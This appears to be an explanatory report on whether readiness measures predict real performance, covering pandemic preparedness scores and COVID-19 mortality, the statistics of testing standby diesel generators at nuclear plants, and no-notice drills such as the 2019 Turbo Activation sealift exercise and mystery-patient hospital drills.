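Cedar's 10% is plausible. Ledesma and colleagues cite a study in Zambia that tested people after death and found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. A later paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), links better preparation to more complete records of both infections and deaths.

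### The defence of the index

Ledesma and colleagues made both corrections for 183 countries. To deal with under-reporting they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic, for 2020 and 2021. To deal with age they calculated a ratio for each country:

Ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the US death rate from COVID-19 in age group i, and pᵢ is the number of people of that age in the country. The sum is the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the US rate. A ratio above 1 means the country did worse than this benchmark. Using the death rates of any of 21 other countries instead gave nearly identical results.

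Before the adjustment for age, GHS scores had a weak correlation of +0.11 with excess deaths per head, which could easily be due to chance. After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. The link remained after an adjustment for income per head. Each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a mortality ratio about 0.21 lower, where the population-weighted world average was 1.79.

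The United States did not fit this pattern. It had the highest score in the world, but its ratio was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that its risk environment, which ranked 30th in the same group, may be a main reason. They point to differing state policies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public.

This study is a good answer to the early correlations, but its evidence is not strong enough to say that it "confirms" the value of preparedness. The link between overall scores and mortality disappeared when the study repeated its analysis with two other sets of excess-death estimates, from WHO and The Economist. Only the risk environment category was still associated with lower mortality.

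The three sets of estimates differ most where records are poorest. For countries scoring below 40, IHME's figures, which Ledesma and colleagues used in their main analysis, are generally two to three times WHO's. In the invented example, halving the estimate of deaths in Cedar would lower the country's ratio from 1.50 to 0.75, the same as Alder's, and the correlation would disappear.

Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets may rely too heavily on reported deaths, which would make badly prepared countries look better than they were. This argument is reasonable, but IHME also had to use a statistical model for almost all countries in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. If its model predicts more deaths in countries with weak institutions, and those countries also score badly on the index, some of the correlation may come from the model. Three of the study's eight authors also worked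 for NTI, which helped produce the index. This is a reason to want independent confirmation, though it does not make the result wrong.

The Lancet study also used IHME's estimates, so the choice of data cannot fully explain the disagreement with it. The Lancet team looked at infections and fatality rates separately and adjusted for more conditions. A good health system might improve some of those conditions, such as smoking, so adjusting for them could hide a real benefit. Ledesma and colleagues adjusted only for age and income in their main analysis, which leaves more room for some other national advantage to explain their result.

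### Islands and income

Islands complicate the comparison because they can control their borders more easily. *The Global Health Security Index*, a briefing by Boyd, Baker and Wilson on their December 2025 study, explains why they analysed 47 island jurisdictions separately from 142 others. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 193 elsewhere. Among islands, a higher GHS score made no meaningful difference to excess deaths. A study that mixes islands with other countries therefore includes many places that had few deaths whatever their score.

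Among the other jurisdictions, higher scores predicted lower mortality, even after adjustments for age, income and government corruption. For a country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher would predict about 27 fewer. Boyd and colleagues used the 2019 scores, which nobody could have altered in response to the pandemic, and newer mortality estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study. Their study is therefore the strongest evidence for the index, although it still depends on modelled deaths in countries with poor records.

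The United Kingdom, which ranked second in the world, counts as an island in this study and so belongs to the group in which scores did not predict performance. Being an island helps mainly if the government restricts travel across its border. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 islands and found that those with longer periods of the strictest border restrictions had lower excess mortality. Cause could run partly the other way, since a government that has kept the virus out has more reason to keep its border closed.

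National income is harder to account for. Rich countries can afford laboratories and plans, which raise their scores, but they can also afford vaccines and intensive care. *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures* (Dieleman, Murray and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the Lancet study, argues that tests of these measures must properly account for national income.

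The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that income matters a great deal. It used only 59 countries, all with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024, which avoided the need to estimate deaths where records were poor. It compared each year's deaths with the number expected from earlier trends. Across all 59 countries, higher GHS scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021.

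Jang and colleagues then separated advanced economies, which averaged 57.9 points on the index, from emerging ones, which averaged 47.4. Within each group the link was weaker, and in most years it was not statistically significant. This suggests that much of the overall pattern came from the difference between richer and poorer countries. It does not prove that preparedness was useless, because a real effect is harder to detect in smaller groups. They conclude that the index may work better as a sign of a country's broader strength than as a predictor of which of two similar countries will do better.

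The category results are consistent with this. In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment had the strongest correlation with age-adjusted mortality, at −0.59, compared with −0.34 for rapid response and −0.29 for health systems. When Jang and colleagues put all six categories into one model for 2021, only early detection and the risk environment stood out. The risk environment was therefore one of the most useful parts of the 2019 index, although it had the least weight. It is also the category that least resembles emergency preparation, since effective government and social stability help a country in most kinds of trouble.

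### Exercises on paper

An index could reward countries for demonstrated readiness. The 2021 GHS Index has an indicator called "exercising response plans", one of seven in the rapid response category. But assessors scored it, like the rest of the index, from public information, which may show that a government held an exercise without showing what went wrong. The UK government, for example, rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 but did not publish the report until 2020.

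Ledesma and colleagues found no clear link between the indicator for exercises and mortality. The correlation was −0.12, compared with −0.23 for having a national emergency plan and −0.60 for government effectiveness. Exercises may still help, because after adjustment for income the plausible effects ranged from a benefit larger than the estimate for the whole rapid response category to slight harm. The indicator also gives little information about how difficult an exercise was or whether anyone fixed the faults it exposed.

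The 2021 edition increased the number of indicators from 34 to 37. The United States still came first, but its score fell from 83.5 to 75.9. This does not necessarily mean that the country had become less prepared, because the indicators had changed. According to the GHS Index website, the index team also researched whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information, to improve later editions. Despite the change in indicators, Ledesma and colleagues obtained nearly identical findings for COVID-19 with either edition.

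### Capacity and the decision to use it

Stoto and colleagues question whether failure to predict COVID-19 deaths should count against these measures. They raise familiar problems with the data, and they add that a single total of deaths over two years is a crude measure of success. It doesn't show whether a country did badly in the first wave and well once vaccines arrived, or whether it kept deaths low but caused great social and economic harm in doing so.

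Stoto and colleagues argue mainly that the JEE and similar tools exist to identify missing capacities so that governments and donors can supply them. They consider these capacities necessary for a good response but not sufficient, because leaders must also activate them and the public must cooperate. Although they accept that leadership and trust are crucial, they point out that countries can hold one another accountable for having a working laboratory but not for having good leaders.

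This is a fair defence of the scores as a list of things to fix. A country found to be unable to test for a dangerous virus should correct that whether or not the overall score predicts deaths. It is a weaker defence of a published ranking, because readers will assume that the country in first place would cope best. Ledesma and colleagues themselves describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans, and say that its measures were never meant to predict how countries would respond in a crisis.

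The claim that these capacities are necessary is also uncertain. Bollyky and colleagues found countries with low scores and low death rates, which counts against the claim if the estimates for those countries are right. These countries may also have had useful capacities that the assessors could not find in public documents. A low score is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the capacity is missing.

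A high score is mainly evidence of availability, which is only one of the four claims involved in saying that a fallback would work. It can show that a country has trained epidemiologists, but not that political leaders will listen to them or that they will still have enough staff and supplies a year into a pandemic. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, wanted future measures to focus on how systems operate under real stress, including where decisions may fail.

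Governments could test some of those points by simulating an outbreak without warning and recording how long ministers take to release money, publish data and act on scientific advice. But the result would apply mainly to the people who took part, and an election could replace them before the next pandemic.

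## What can a run of passed tests prove about the next real demand?

A government might manage one surprise outbreak drill every few years, but the owner of a standby generator can test it every month and have 120 results after ten years. Even if all 120 are passes, the generator could still have a one-in-ten chance of failing in the next blackout, mostly because of faults that the tests cannot detect.

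Nuclear power stations offer unusually good evidence on this question. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has paid for decades of research on their emergency diesel generators, covering both tests and real losses of power.

### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that a standby system develops hidden failures at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. Staff test it at intervals of τ (tau) years. For now, assume that each test detects any fault and that staff repair it immediately. The chance that the system is broken when a real demand arrives then follows in three steps:

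1. Just after a test, the chance is zero, because the system has just worked.
2. At a time t after the test, the chance that a fault has developed is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small this is very close to λt, so the chance rises in almost a straight line and reaches about λτ just before the next test.
3. A real demand could come at any point between two tests. The average height of a straight line that rises from 0 to λτ is half its final height.

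Average chance of failure ≈ λτ/2

Suppose a generator develops one hidden failure every ten years on average, so λ is 0.1, and staff test it monthly, so τ is 1/12. The average chance that it fails when needed is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.4%. This is equivalent to the generator being broken for a day and a half each year without anyone knowing. Testing yearly instead would raise the chance to about 5%.

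The formula assumes that demands come at random times. A hospital that tests its generator once a year, just after the Atlantic hurricane season ends in November, would start the next season with a 5% chance of a hidden failure and finish it with almost 10%. Moving the test to the end of May would keep the chance below 5% all season at no extra cost.

Test results can make such a system look worse than it is, because each test comes at the end of an interval, when a fault is most likely to be present. In the monthly example, about 0.8% of tests would fail, which is twice the average chance of failure on a real demand. This applies only to faults that develop while the system is idle. Other failures are caused by the strain of starting, and are as likely after a day's wait as after a month's. If those account for the 0.8%, real demands will fail as often as tests, and testing more frequently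 will not help. A log of monthly tests would look the same in both cases, so the owner would have to compare machines tested at different intervals to tell which kind of failure is occurring.

### Faults outside the test

Few tests detect every fault. Suppose that the monthly test covers only 80% of the generator's failures, and nobody checks for the rest until an overhaul after ten years. The tests then cover failures that occur at a rate of 0.08 a year and miss others that occur at 0.02 a year. The same formula works for each group, with its own interval:

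- Covered by the test: 0.08 × 1/12 ÷ 2 = 0.3%
- Not covered: 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 10%

The total is about 10%, compared with 0.4% when the test covered everything. (The straight-line approximation is slightly too high over ten years; the exact total is 9.7%.) Nearly all of it comes from faults the test doesn't cover. Weekly tests would reduce the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point, while adding one complete test every 18 months would reduce it to about 1.8%. An owner with money for more testing should therefore usually spend it on a more thorough test.

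This generator has a 45% chance of passing all 120 monthly tests in ten years, but by then there is also an 18% chance that it has a fault that the tests don't cover.

Monthly tests of emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants have left out parts of the system that a real emergency would use. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so its cooling equipment needs electricity even when the grid fails. Once a diesel generator has started, a device called a sequencer switches on the plant's safety equipment in stages so that the engine does not take the whole load at once. Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*, noted that the monthly tests in the NRC's guidance did not exercise the sequencer or the automatic start circuits. A fuller test, about every 18 months, covered both and included a 24-hour run.

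Grant and colleagues therefore excluded the monthly results when they estimated reliability. They counted only the fuller tests and real losses of voltage that required the generator to power its equipment. This left them with far fewer results, but more partial tests could not have shown whether the parts they left out would work.

Short tests also miss faults that take time to appear. In the fuller tests, 27 generators failed after starting successfully. Eleven failed in the first half-hour, 15 between then and the fourteenth hour, and only one in the last ten hours. Many of the leaks and loose parts appeared after more than an hour, so a short monthly run might have missed them.

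This pattern also casts doubt on the constant failure rate in Marqusee and Stringer's formula for long blackouts. Grant and colleagues estimated that the hourly failure rate in the last ten hours of a 24-hour test run was about a hundredth of the rate in the first half-hour. That is encouraging for anyone who needs a generator to run for days, but Grant and colleagues declined to extrapolate even to 72 hours.

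### How many passes are enough?

A generator's reliability, R, is the chance that it works on any one demand. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing n in a row is Rⁿ. A generator with a reliability of 95% would pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, so ten passes are poor evidence that a generator's reliability is higher than 95%.

After 59 tests, the chance of an unbroken run of passes falls below 5%. A less reliable generator would have an even smaller chance. An owner who sees 59 passes and no failures can therefore claim a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. In general, to claim reliability R with confidence C, the owner needs enough tests to make Rⁿ no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

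n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

The inequality changes direction because ln(R) is negative. The table uses 95% confidence throughout.

| Reliability to be shown | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed with monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 95% | 59 | 4.9 years |
| 97.5% | 119 | 9.9 years |
| 99% | 299 | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250 years |

Dividing 3 by the largest acceptable chance of failure gives roughly the number of tests needed if none fail. Any failure raises that number. For example, showing 95% reliability takes 59 tests with no failures, but 93 with one.

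Here, 95% confidence means that a generator with less than 95% reliability would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests. The probability that this particular generator is at least 95% reliable also depends on how reliable such generators usually are, so it may not be 95%.

The tests also have to be independent and alike. Staff could start an engine 59 times in a weekend, but after the first start they would be testing a warm engine whose parts had not had a month to deteriorate. If they spread the tests over five years, they will have replaced parts along the way, so the early results will only partly apply to the current engine.

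The hypothetical generator with 120 passes meets the requirement for 97.5% reliability, although its average reliability on a real demand is about 90%. Both figures are correct because the formula gives the chance of passing another monthly test, while a real blackout also depends on parts that the test leaves out.

A short record is even weaker evidence. In the NRC's *Item B-56*, plants' reports suggested that their diesel generators started on only about 94% of demands, against a goal of 99% for new plants. An interim NRC programme called for more frequent tests of any generator that had failed at least twice in its last 20 demands. A generator with 95% reliability would have a 26% probability of failing that often in any set of 20 demands, while one with only 90% reliability would have a 39% probability of failing less often.

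Owners of many similar machines can collect results faster by pooling them. Testing 59 randomly chosen generators once each provides as much information about the group's average reliability as testing one generator 59 times provides about that generator. Similarly, the owner of a reserve fleet can learn about all its ships by testing some of them. But an average can hide a bad machine. Grant and colleagues found real differences between nuclear plants, including between reactors at the same site, and warned that combining a site's results could hide those differences.

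### Demands too rare to sample

Only demands of the kind that matters count as tests in the formula. For a flood that comes once every 50 years, 59 demands would take almost 3,000 years. One success in such a flood would show, with 95% confidence, only that reliability is at least 5%. Ten successes would raise that minimum to 74%.

Combining results from different places helps less when the same event tested them all. If a hurricane reaches 20 hospitals, the same storm surge and fuel shortage may affect them all, so their results are not 20 independent trials. Likewise, COVID-19 tested nearly every country with the same virus.

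Ordinary tests cannot make up the number either, because they leave out the flood. (Rare events cause the same difficulty for anyone measuring whether people would notice a fault that they almost never see.)

The owner can instead test parts of the rare event separately. For a flood, staff might run the generator at full load for two days without a fuel delivery, and on another occasion switch off everything below the expected water level. Each test can provide good evidence about one part, but five independent parts that each work 95% of the time will all work together only 77% of the time. The parts may also interact. For example, an engine might overheat only when it carries a full load during a heatwave. A claim about a very rare event therefore always depends partly on engineering judgement about what could go wrong.

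### Two generators with one weakness

The failure rates of backups can be multiplied together only if the backups fail independently. Suppose a plant has two generators, either of which can carry the whole load, and each fails on 5% of demands. If their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of demands.

Now suppose that one in ten of each generator's failures has a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, and disables both machines. Shared causes then strike on 0.5% of demands. The other failures still happen independently, at 4.5% for each generator:

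Chance that both fail ≈ 0.5% + (4.5% × 4.5%) = 0.7%

This is almost three times the independent figure, and most of it comes from the shared causes. A third generator with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 0.5%. Halving the number of shared failures, perhaps by giving each machine its own fuel supply, would reduce it slightly further and might cost much less.

Data from nuclear plants suggest that the example is not too pessimistic. Grant and colleagues estimated that a generator would fail to start or to run for 24 hours on about 5% of demands, excluding demands that came while it was down for maintenance. They also found four common-cause failures in 336 tests or real demands involving several generators at a plant, and estimated the rate of such failures at 1.2%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 2.4%.

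That estimate is rough. One of the four failures happened after a successful run, while staff were returning the generators to standby. Two others happened at plants with more than two generators, where more machines could share a fault. Plants also tested their generators one at a time, so the researchers had to look for similar faults in several machines during the same round of tests.

A newer study shows how shared weaknesses limit the value of extra backups. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, modelled the emergency power systems of 93 US reactors and grouped them by how many generators or other power sources they had, any one of which would be enough. The last column below shows what would happen if each source failed 5% of the time, independently of the others.

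| Emergency power sources | Modelled chance that the whole system fails within 24 hours | Chance if 5% failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| Three | 0.13% | 0.0125% |
| Four or more | 0.045% | 0.0006% or less |

The modelled risk is close to the figure that assumes independent failures when a plant has two sources, but at least 70 times that figure when it has four or more. Shared generator faults explain only part of this gap, because the model also includes cooling and electrical connections, and plants differ in design. Still, if a plant already has three or four generators, buying another is unlikely to be the best use of money.

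Owners can also find shared faults sooner by staggering tests. If staff test two generators monthly but two weeks apart, a fault present in both will show up within about two weeks. This helps only if they check the other generator as soon as one fails.

### Did the tests predict real performance?

Grant and colleagues took their reliability targets from *Station Blackout* (1988), the NRC's guidance on losing all grid and emergency power. The targets were 95% for generators at some plants and 97.5% at others. No single generator could have demonstrated either figure through the fuller tests alone. At one test every 18 months, the 59 tests needed for even the lower target would take 88 years. Grant and colleagues therefore combined evidence from many plants to estimate the reliability of each plant's generators over an eight-hour run.

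| | Plants with a 95% target | Plants with a 97.5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 44 | 19 |
| Average reliability, ignoring maintenance | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Plants meeting the target | 44 | 18 |
| Average reliability, counting maintenance | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Plants meeting the target | 40 | 0 |

Maintenance made such a difference because a generator cannot start while it is being serviced. The analysis behind the NRC's rule had assumed that maintenance would make a generator unavailable less than 1% of the time. In practice, when a reactor was not shut down, 3 of 112 real demands came while the generator was out of service for maintenance. The sample is small, but maintenance accounted for about 70% of the estimated unreliability. Tests could not have shown this, because staff do not usually begin a test while a generator is under repair.

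The tests predicted well how often generators would fail to start in real demands. Generators failed to start in 17 of 1,364 attempts during the fuller tests (1.2%) and in 2 of 181 real demands (1.1%). With only two real failures, however, the real rate could plausibly have been from about 0.1% to 4%.

Some of the failures on real demands came from temperature and pressure switches that intermittently shut the engine down. In about half of these cases, staff found no cause and restarted the generator without repairing anything. One investigation left safety equipment without power for two and a half hours. An intermittent fault may not appear during a test, which undermines the earlier assumption that testing always reveals faults.

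Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, made a larger comparison. Over 95% of the demands in the industry's data were tests, so he checked whether estimates from all the data were consistent with what happened in real losses of voltage from 2003 to 2022:

- Starting: there were no failures in 597 demands, compared with 1.3 expected.
- Taking the load and running for the first hour: there was one failure in 347 demands, compared with 1.1 expected.
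- Running after the first hour: there were four failures in 5,346 hours, compared with 6.3 expected.

These results are reassuring, but they cannot show that the estimates are exact. By the formula for failure-free tests, 597 successes show with 95% confidence that starting reliability is at least 99.5%. The industry estimate was about 99.8%, so the true chance of a failed start could be twice the estimated 0.2% and still be consistent with twenty years of experience at 95 plants.

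A starting reliability of 99.8% is far better than the 94% of the 1970s, but some of this improvement may come from counting differently. The newer figure includes partial tests and excludes the sequencer. Both studies count any loss of voltage that requires the generator to power its safety equipment as a real demand, even on an otherwise normal day. Agreement between tests and these demands is therefore good evidence of how a generator would perform in the next ordinary power failure, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in an earthquake.

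If a generator fails in a real emergency, staff may be unable to repair it in time. Ma reports that only about one failure in 15 was recoverable, and half of unplanned outages lasted longer than about 15 hours. This is a strong reason to find faults through testing.

### When testing causes damage

Testing can also wear out the machine. NRC's *Fast Cold Starts of Diesel Generators* (December 1983) described widespread industry concern about tests that rapidly accelerated and loaded an engine without first lubricating or warming it. The NRC did not yet know how much harm these tests caused, so it asked plants how often they ran them and what effects they had seen.

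By July 1984, NRC staff had concluded in *Proposed Staff Actions to Improve and Maintain Diesel Generator Reliability* (1984) that these tests caused premature engine degradation, and they asked plants how they would reduce such testing. Later work supported this view. In *Results of Diesel Generator Aging Study*, Beckjord listed the harmful effect of fast-start testing among the documented regulatory issues. In *Maintenance concepts for Emergency Diesel Generator sets in nuclear power plants*, Gustafson and Kotowski blamed a combination of fast starts, rapid loading, short runs and long periods of idleness.

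More frequent tests shorten the time that a fault can stay hidden, but they also do more damage. The best interval balances the two. Let h be the readiness lost through each test, measured in years. It includes the time when the generator is unavailable during the test and for repairs that the test makes necessary, plus an allowance for wear. An owner who tests every τ years carries out 1/τ tests a year, so:

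Average chance of failure ≈ λτ/2 + h/τ

The first term grows as the interval gets longer, and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − h/τ², to zero gives the interval with the lowest total:

Best τ = √(2h/λ)

Suppose again that λ is 0.1 a year, and that each test takes away four hours of readiness, or 0.00046 years. The best interval between tests is about 0.096 years, or 35 days, and the average chance of failure is just under 1%. Testing every month or every six weeks gives almost the same result. Weekly tests would raise the chance to about 2.5%, and yearly tests to about 5%. If each test took away three times as much readiness, the best interval would rise to 60 days.

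h is hard to estimate. Engineers can agree that cold starts damage an engine without knowing how many hours of readiness each start takes away. The calculation is still useful for ruling out extremes, such as testing a generator every week on the assumption that more testing is always safer.

Changing the test interval does not reduce the risk from mistakes that leave the generator broken after a test. Suppose staff forget to reopen a fuel valve after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of failure at any interval, because testing twice as often doubles the number of mistakes but halves the time each one lasts. Having a second person check the valve would help more.

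The formula also shows why the NRC's early policy of testing unreliable generators more often was attractive. If faults develop four times as fast, the best interval between tests is half as long. But if a generator is failing because of wear from cold starts, more cold starts are likely to make it worse. *Forwarding of Proposed NRC Generic Letter Regarding Removal of Accelerated Testing* (Grimes, 1994) shows the NRC preparing to drop accelerated testing from plants' technical specifications.

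Plants can also make each test gentler. In its reply to the 1984 letter, the Mississippi utility MP&L recommended lubricating the engine before planned starts, though it still wanted to demonstrate a cold fast start as an exception. Lubrication reduces wear but makes the test less like a real blackout. The compromise is sensible because frequent gentle tests can find most faults, and an occasional cold start checks for the rest. The Joint Commission instead bans warming up the engine, which makes US hospitals' monthly tests more realistic but adds the wear of a dozen cold starts a year.

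## What does a no-notice drill show that an announced one does not?

The calculations about runs of passed tests assume that each test is a fair sample of the equipment's condition. A test is not a fair sample if staff know the date and prepare, which is the main reason for holding no-notice drills.

In 2019 the US military activated 33 reserve ships without warning and estimated that only about 41% of the fleet would have done its job, less than half its goal. Surprise does not always change the result, though. When researchers in Denmark randomly assigned hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections, inspectors did not find significantly more problems when they came unannounced.

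### What preparation time hides

An organisation that knows a drill is coming can improve its result. A hospital can move its most experienced nurses onto the shift that inspectors will see, a shipowner can hurry through repairs that have waited for months, and staff can rehearse answers to the questions they expect. The repairs have some lasting value, but the nurses go back to their own wards afterwards.

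Suppose that 20 of 100 standby generators have hidden faults, and that a week's notice lets their owners find and repair 15 of them. An announced test would then show a failure rate of 5%, while a surprise test would have shown 20%. The lower rate applies to an emergency with a week's warning, and the higher rate to a sudden blackout. The notice before a test should therefore match the warning that the real event would give. Hospitals usually have a few days to prepare for a hurricane, so a test with two days' notice is a fair rehearsal for one.

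*The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* traces this effect in a hospital that knew its inspection dates in advance. Its performance rose steeply before the inspection, dropped immediately afterwards and then levelled off for the rest of a three-year cycle. Seven quality measures fell significantly straight after the inspection and only two rose. Some of the improvement lasted, but the inspectors saw the hospital near its best. The study covers only one hospital, so it cannot show how common this pattern is.

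### What organisers can keep secret

Organisers can hide four things, and each prevents a different kind of preparation:

- The date. Hiding it prevents last-minute repairs and special staff rotas.
- The unit chosen. If a shipping company knows which of its ships the navy will call, it can keep that one in good order and neglect the rest.
- The scenario. Staff who know that the drill will involve measles can read about measles the night before.
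- The measure. If staff know that evaluators will time how quickly a patient gets a mask, they may concentrate on masks and forget to wash their hands.

Organisers must set the minimum service level before the test, and judging staff by a standard they hadn't been told about would be unfair. Organisers can publish the whole standard but keep secret which parts they will check on the day.

Secrecy can also be partial. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* distinguishes unannounced inspections from short-notice ones, where a hospital might get 48 hours' warning. The Joint Commission has used unannounced visits in the United States since 2006, while Australia requires short-notice assessments for all its hospitals. A hospital can change its staff rota in two days, even though it can't finish most building repairs in that time.

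### Turbo Activation 19-Plus

The United States keeps a reserve of cargo ships to carry military vehicles and supplies overseas in a war. The Navy's Military Sealift Command manages some of them, and the Maritime Administration, a civilian agency, manages the rest. The ships usually wait in port, and many are supposed to be ready to sail within five days of an order.

The military learned during the Gulf War that some of its reserve ships could not be ready on time. According to gCaptain, a maritime news site, the government activated 17 reserve vehicle carriers, all of which should have been ready in five days. The Cape Lambert took 60 days and the Cape Diamond took 131. Another ship, the Antares, was due for a major overhaul but sailed anyway because the military needed every ship it had. It broke down in the Atlantic, and a tug towed it to Spain.

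These problems led to a series of surprise drills called Turbo Activation. U.S. Transportation Command (2019), which runs the series, says it has tested ships without notice since 1994, usually a few at a time. On 16 September 2019 it began a much larger exercise, Turbo Activation 19-Plus. The command put the 61 ships of the reserve fleet in random order and eventually activated 33 of them. Each had 120 hours to get ready for sea, and then had to sail and show that it worked.

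The command combined three results into an overall score:

| Stage | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported ready before the exercise | 39 of 61 ships | 63.9% |
| Ready for sea within 120 hours | 27 of 33 ships | 81.8% |
| Performed its mission at sea | Probably 21 of 27 ships | 77.8% |
| All three multiplied together | About 25 of 61 ships | 40.7% |
| Goal | About 52 of 61 ships | 85% |

Inside Defense reported the first result from the command's account of the exercise, which its deputy commander, Vice Admiral Dee Mewbourne, signed that December. Mewbourne warned that the low rate would leave fewer ships able to respond immediately and could delay the movement of forces. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) pointed out that the second result, 27 of 33, was just above the target of 80%. A drill that ended when the ships were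 ready to leave port would have been a success.

Several ships started but then had trouble at sea that kept their output too low. According to gCaptain's *Turbo Activation 19-Plus*, none of the large vehicle carriers completed its speed run. On the Fisher, the bolts holding a turbocharger sheared, which limited the ship to 18 knots. A cooling problem kept the Benavidez to 16.4 knots. On the Mendonca, two main engines could not share their load properly, a fault serious enough to cast doubt on whether the ship should cross an ocean.

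The command seems to have based the 77.8% only on the ships that had been ready on time. This is an inference from the arithmetic: 77.8% equals 21 out of 27, while nine failures among 32 ships would give 71.9%. Using 71.9% would make the final score 37.6%, which is also far below the goal.

More importantly, multiplying the three rates is correct only if the command had already listed every ship it activated as ready. In that case, the score means that 63.9% of the fleet was ready on paper, and that 63.6% of those ships would have sailed on time and performed properly. If the 33 ships came from the whole fleet, multiplying would count the unready ships twice. The better estimate would then be 21 of 33, or about 64%, which would still miss the goal by a wide margin.

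On the first reading, ships that their managers had already reported as unready account for 36 of the 59 percentage points between the actual score and a perfect one. The drill revealed the other 23 points, split equally between ships that were late and ships that performed badly. Nobody ran a matching exercise with notice, so how many of these faults managers would have repaired if they had known the date is unknown. An announced voyage might well have exposed some of the same engine problems.

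The exercise also gave some information about which reports to trust. Ships with major known faults that still counted as ready passed 60% of the time, compared with 92.6% of ships with minor faults. If no ship counts more than once, these figures can only be 3 of 5 and 25 of 27. A gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence, although the result is hardly surprising. (Together the two groups passed 28 times out of 32, or 87.5%, so the command must have used a different definition of success here.)

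Even the reported 63.9% may have been too high. A 2020-series report by the US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General found that Military Sealift Command had not accurately reported the readiness of 15 of its reserve ships. Officials calculated the fleet's capacity by adding up the cargo space of ships listed as available, including those listed as "available with limitations".

### How many ships to call, and which

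Random selection made the exercise much more informative. If managers had chosen the ships, they could have offered the best ones, and the results would have shown little about the others. Random selection also gives managers a reason to keep every ship ready.

The number of ships activated mattered too. Suppose that 31 of the 39 ships listed as ready could sail on time. If a drill activated four of the 39 at random, there would be a 38% chance that all four sailed on time, which could easily persuade the command that the whole fleet was ready. Activating 33 left only six untested. Since 27 of the 33 were on time, the share for all 39 must be between 69% (if the other six would all have been late) and 85% (if none would). That range applies only to the week of the drill, because ships continue to deteriorate afterward.

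A large drill also tests resources that ships share. The command said it wanted to stress the network that maintains, crews and operates the fleet. If it activates one ship, her manager can borrow an engineer or a spare pump from a similar ship nearby, but not if it activates every ship of that type on the same morning. gCaptain's *Turbo Activation Ready Set Sealift* describes a weakness of this kind in a later exercise, held after the COVID-19 pandemic began. That exercise did not include all the ships of any one class, so each ship that sailed had a sister ship that could have supplied parts and possibly crew.

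Organisers should therefore sometimes activate a whole class at once, even though this makes the sample less random. They should report results by cargo space as well as by number of ships. A count gives small and very large ships the same weight, so it understates how much capacity the fleet has lost when the largest ships perform worst.

### What the exercise left out

The ships in Turbo Activation 19-Plus carried no cargo and spent only about three days at sea, so the exercise did not show whether soldiers could load them quickly or whether their engines would last for a voyage of several weeks. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* also concludes that Turbo Activation does not accurately reflect what a real operation would demand of the ships.

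A drill of a few days also cannot test whether there are enough sailors for a prolonged effort, because nobody needs to be replaced in that time. Maritime Administrator Mark Buzby told Defense News that there were enough sailors for an initial activation but that a prolonged effort would suffer. The government could test this by asking for the names of a second crew for each ship, checking that no sailor appears on two lists, and telephoning a random sample to ask how soon they could report.

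RAND also found that the standard itself required ships to arrive earlier than the rest of the delivery system could reasonably support. If an army unit needs ten days to bring its vehicles to the port, a ship ready in five days has no advantage over one ready in nine. A better drill would start at the unit's barracks and end when its vehicles are on the ship.

There is less public evidence on the fleet's present condition. The results of the later activation had not been published when gCaptain wrote about it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) has since examined how effectively the Navy is renewing the fleet by extending the lives of old ships, buying used ones and building new ones. That work concerns future readiness and does not update the 40.7% figure, which is now seven years old and too old to show the fleet's readiness today.

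### Patients who were actors

Hospitals need to recognise dangerous infections before a patient spends an hour in a crowded waiting room. From December 2015 to May 2016, New York City's health department tested whether they did by sending actors to emergency departments. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 of these "mystery patient" drills at 49 hospitals.

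Each actor reported a recent fever. Some also reported a rash after a trip to Europe, which suggested measles, and simulated the rash with make-up. The others reported breathing problems after a trip to the Middle East, which suggested a coronavirus disease called MERS. No more than two employees at each hospital knew about the visit, and they helped to arrange it. An evaluator came in separately and watched.

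Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of drills, and 39% of hospitals failed at least once. Staff typically took 1.5 minutes to provide a mask and 8.5 minutes to isolate the patient. They did both in 88% of drills when they asked about recent travel, compared with 21% when nobody asked. Only 36% of staff cleaned their hands, a kind of lapse that an announced drill would probably hide.

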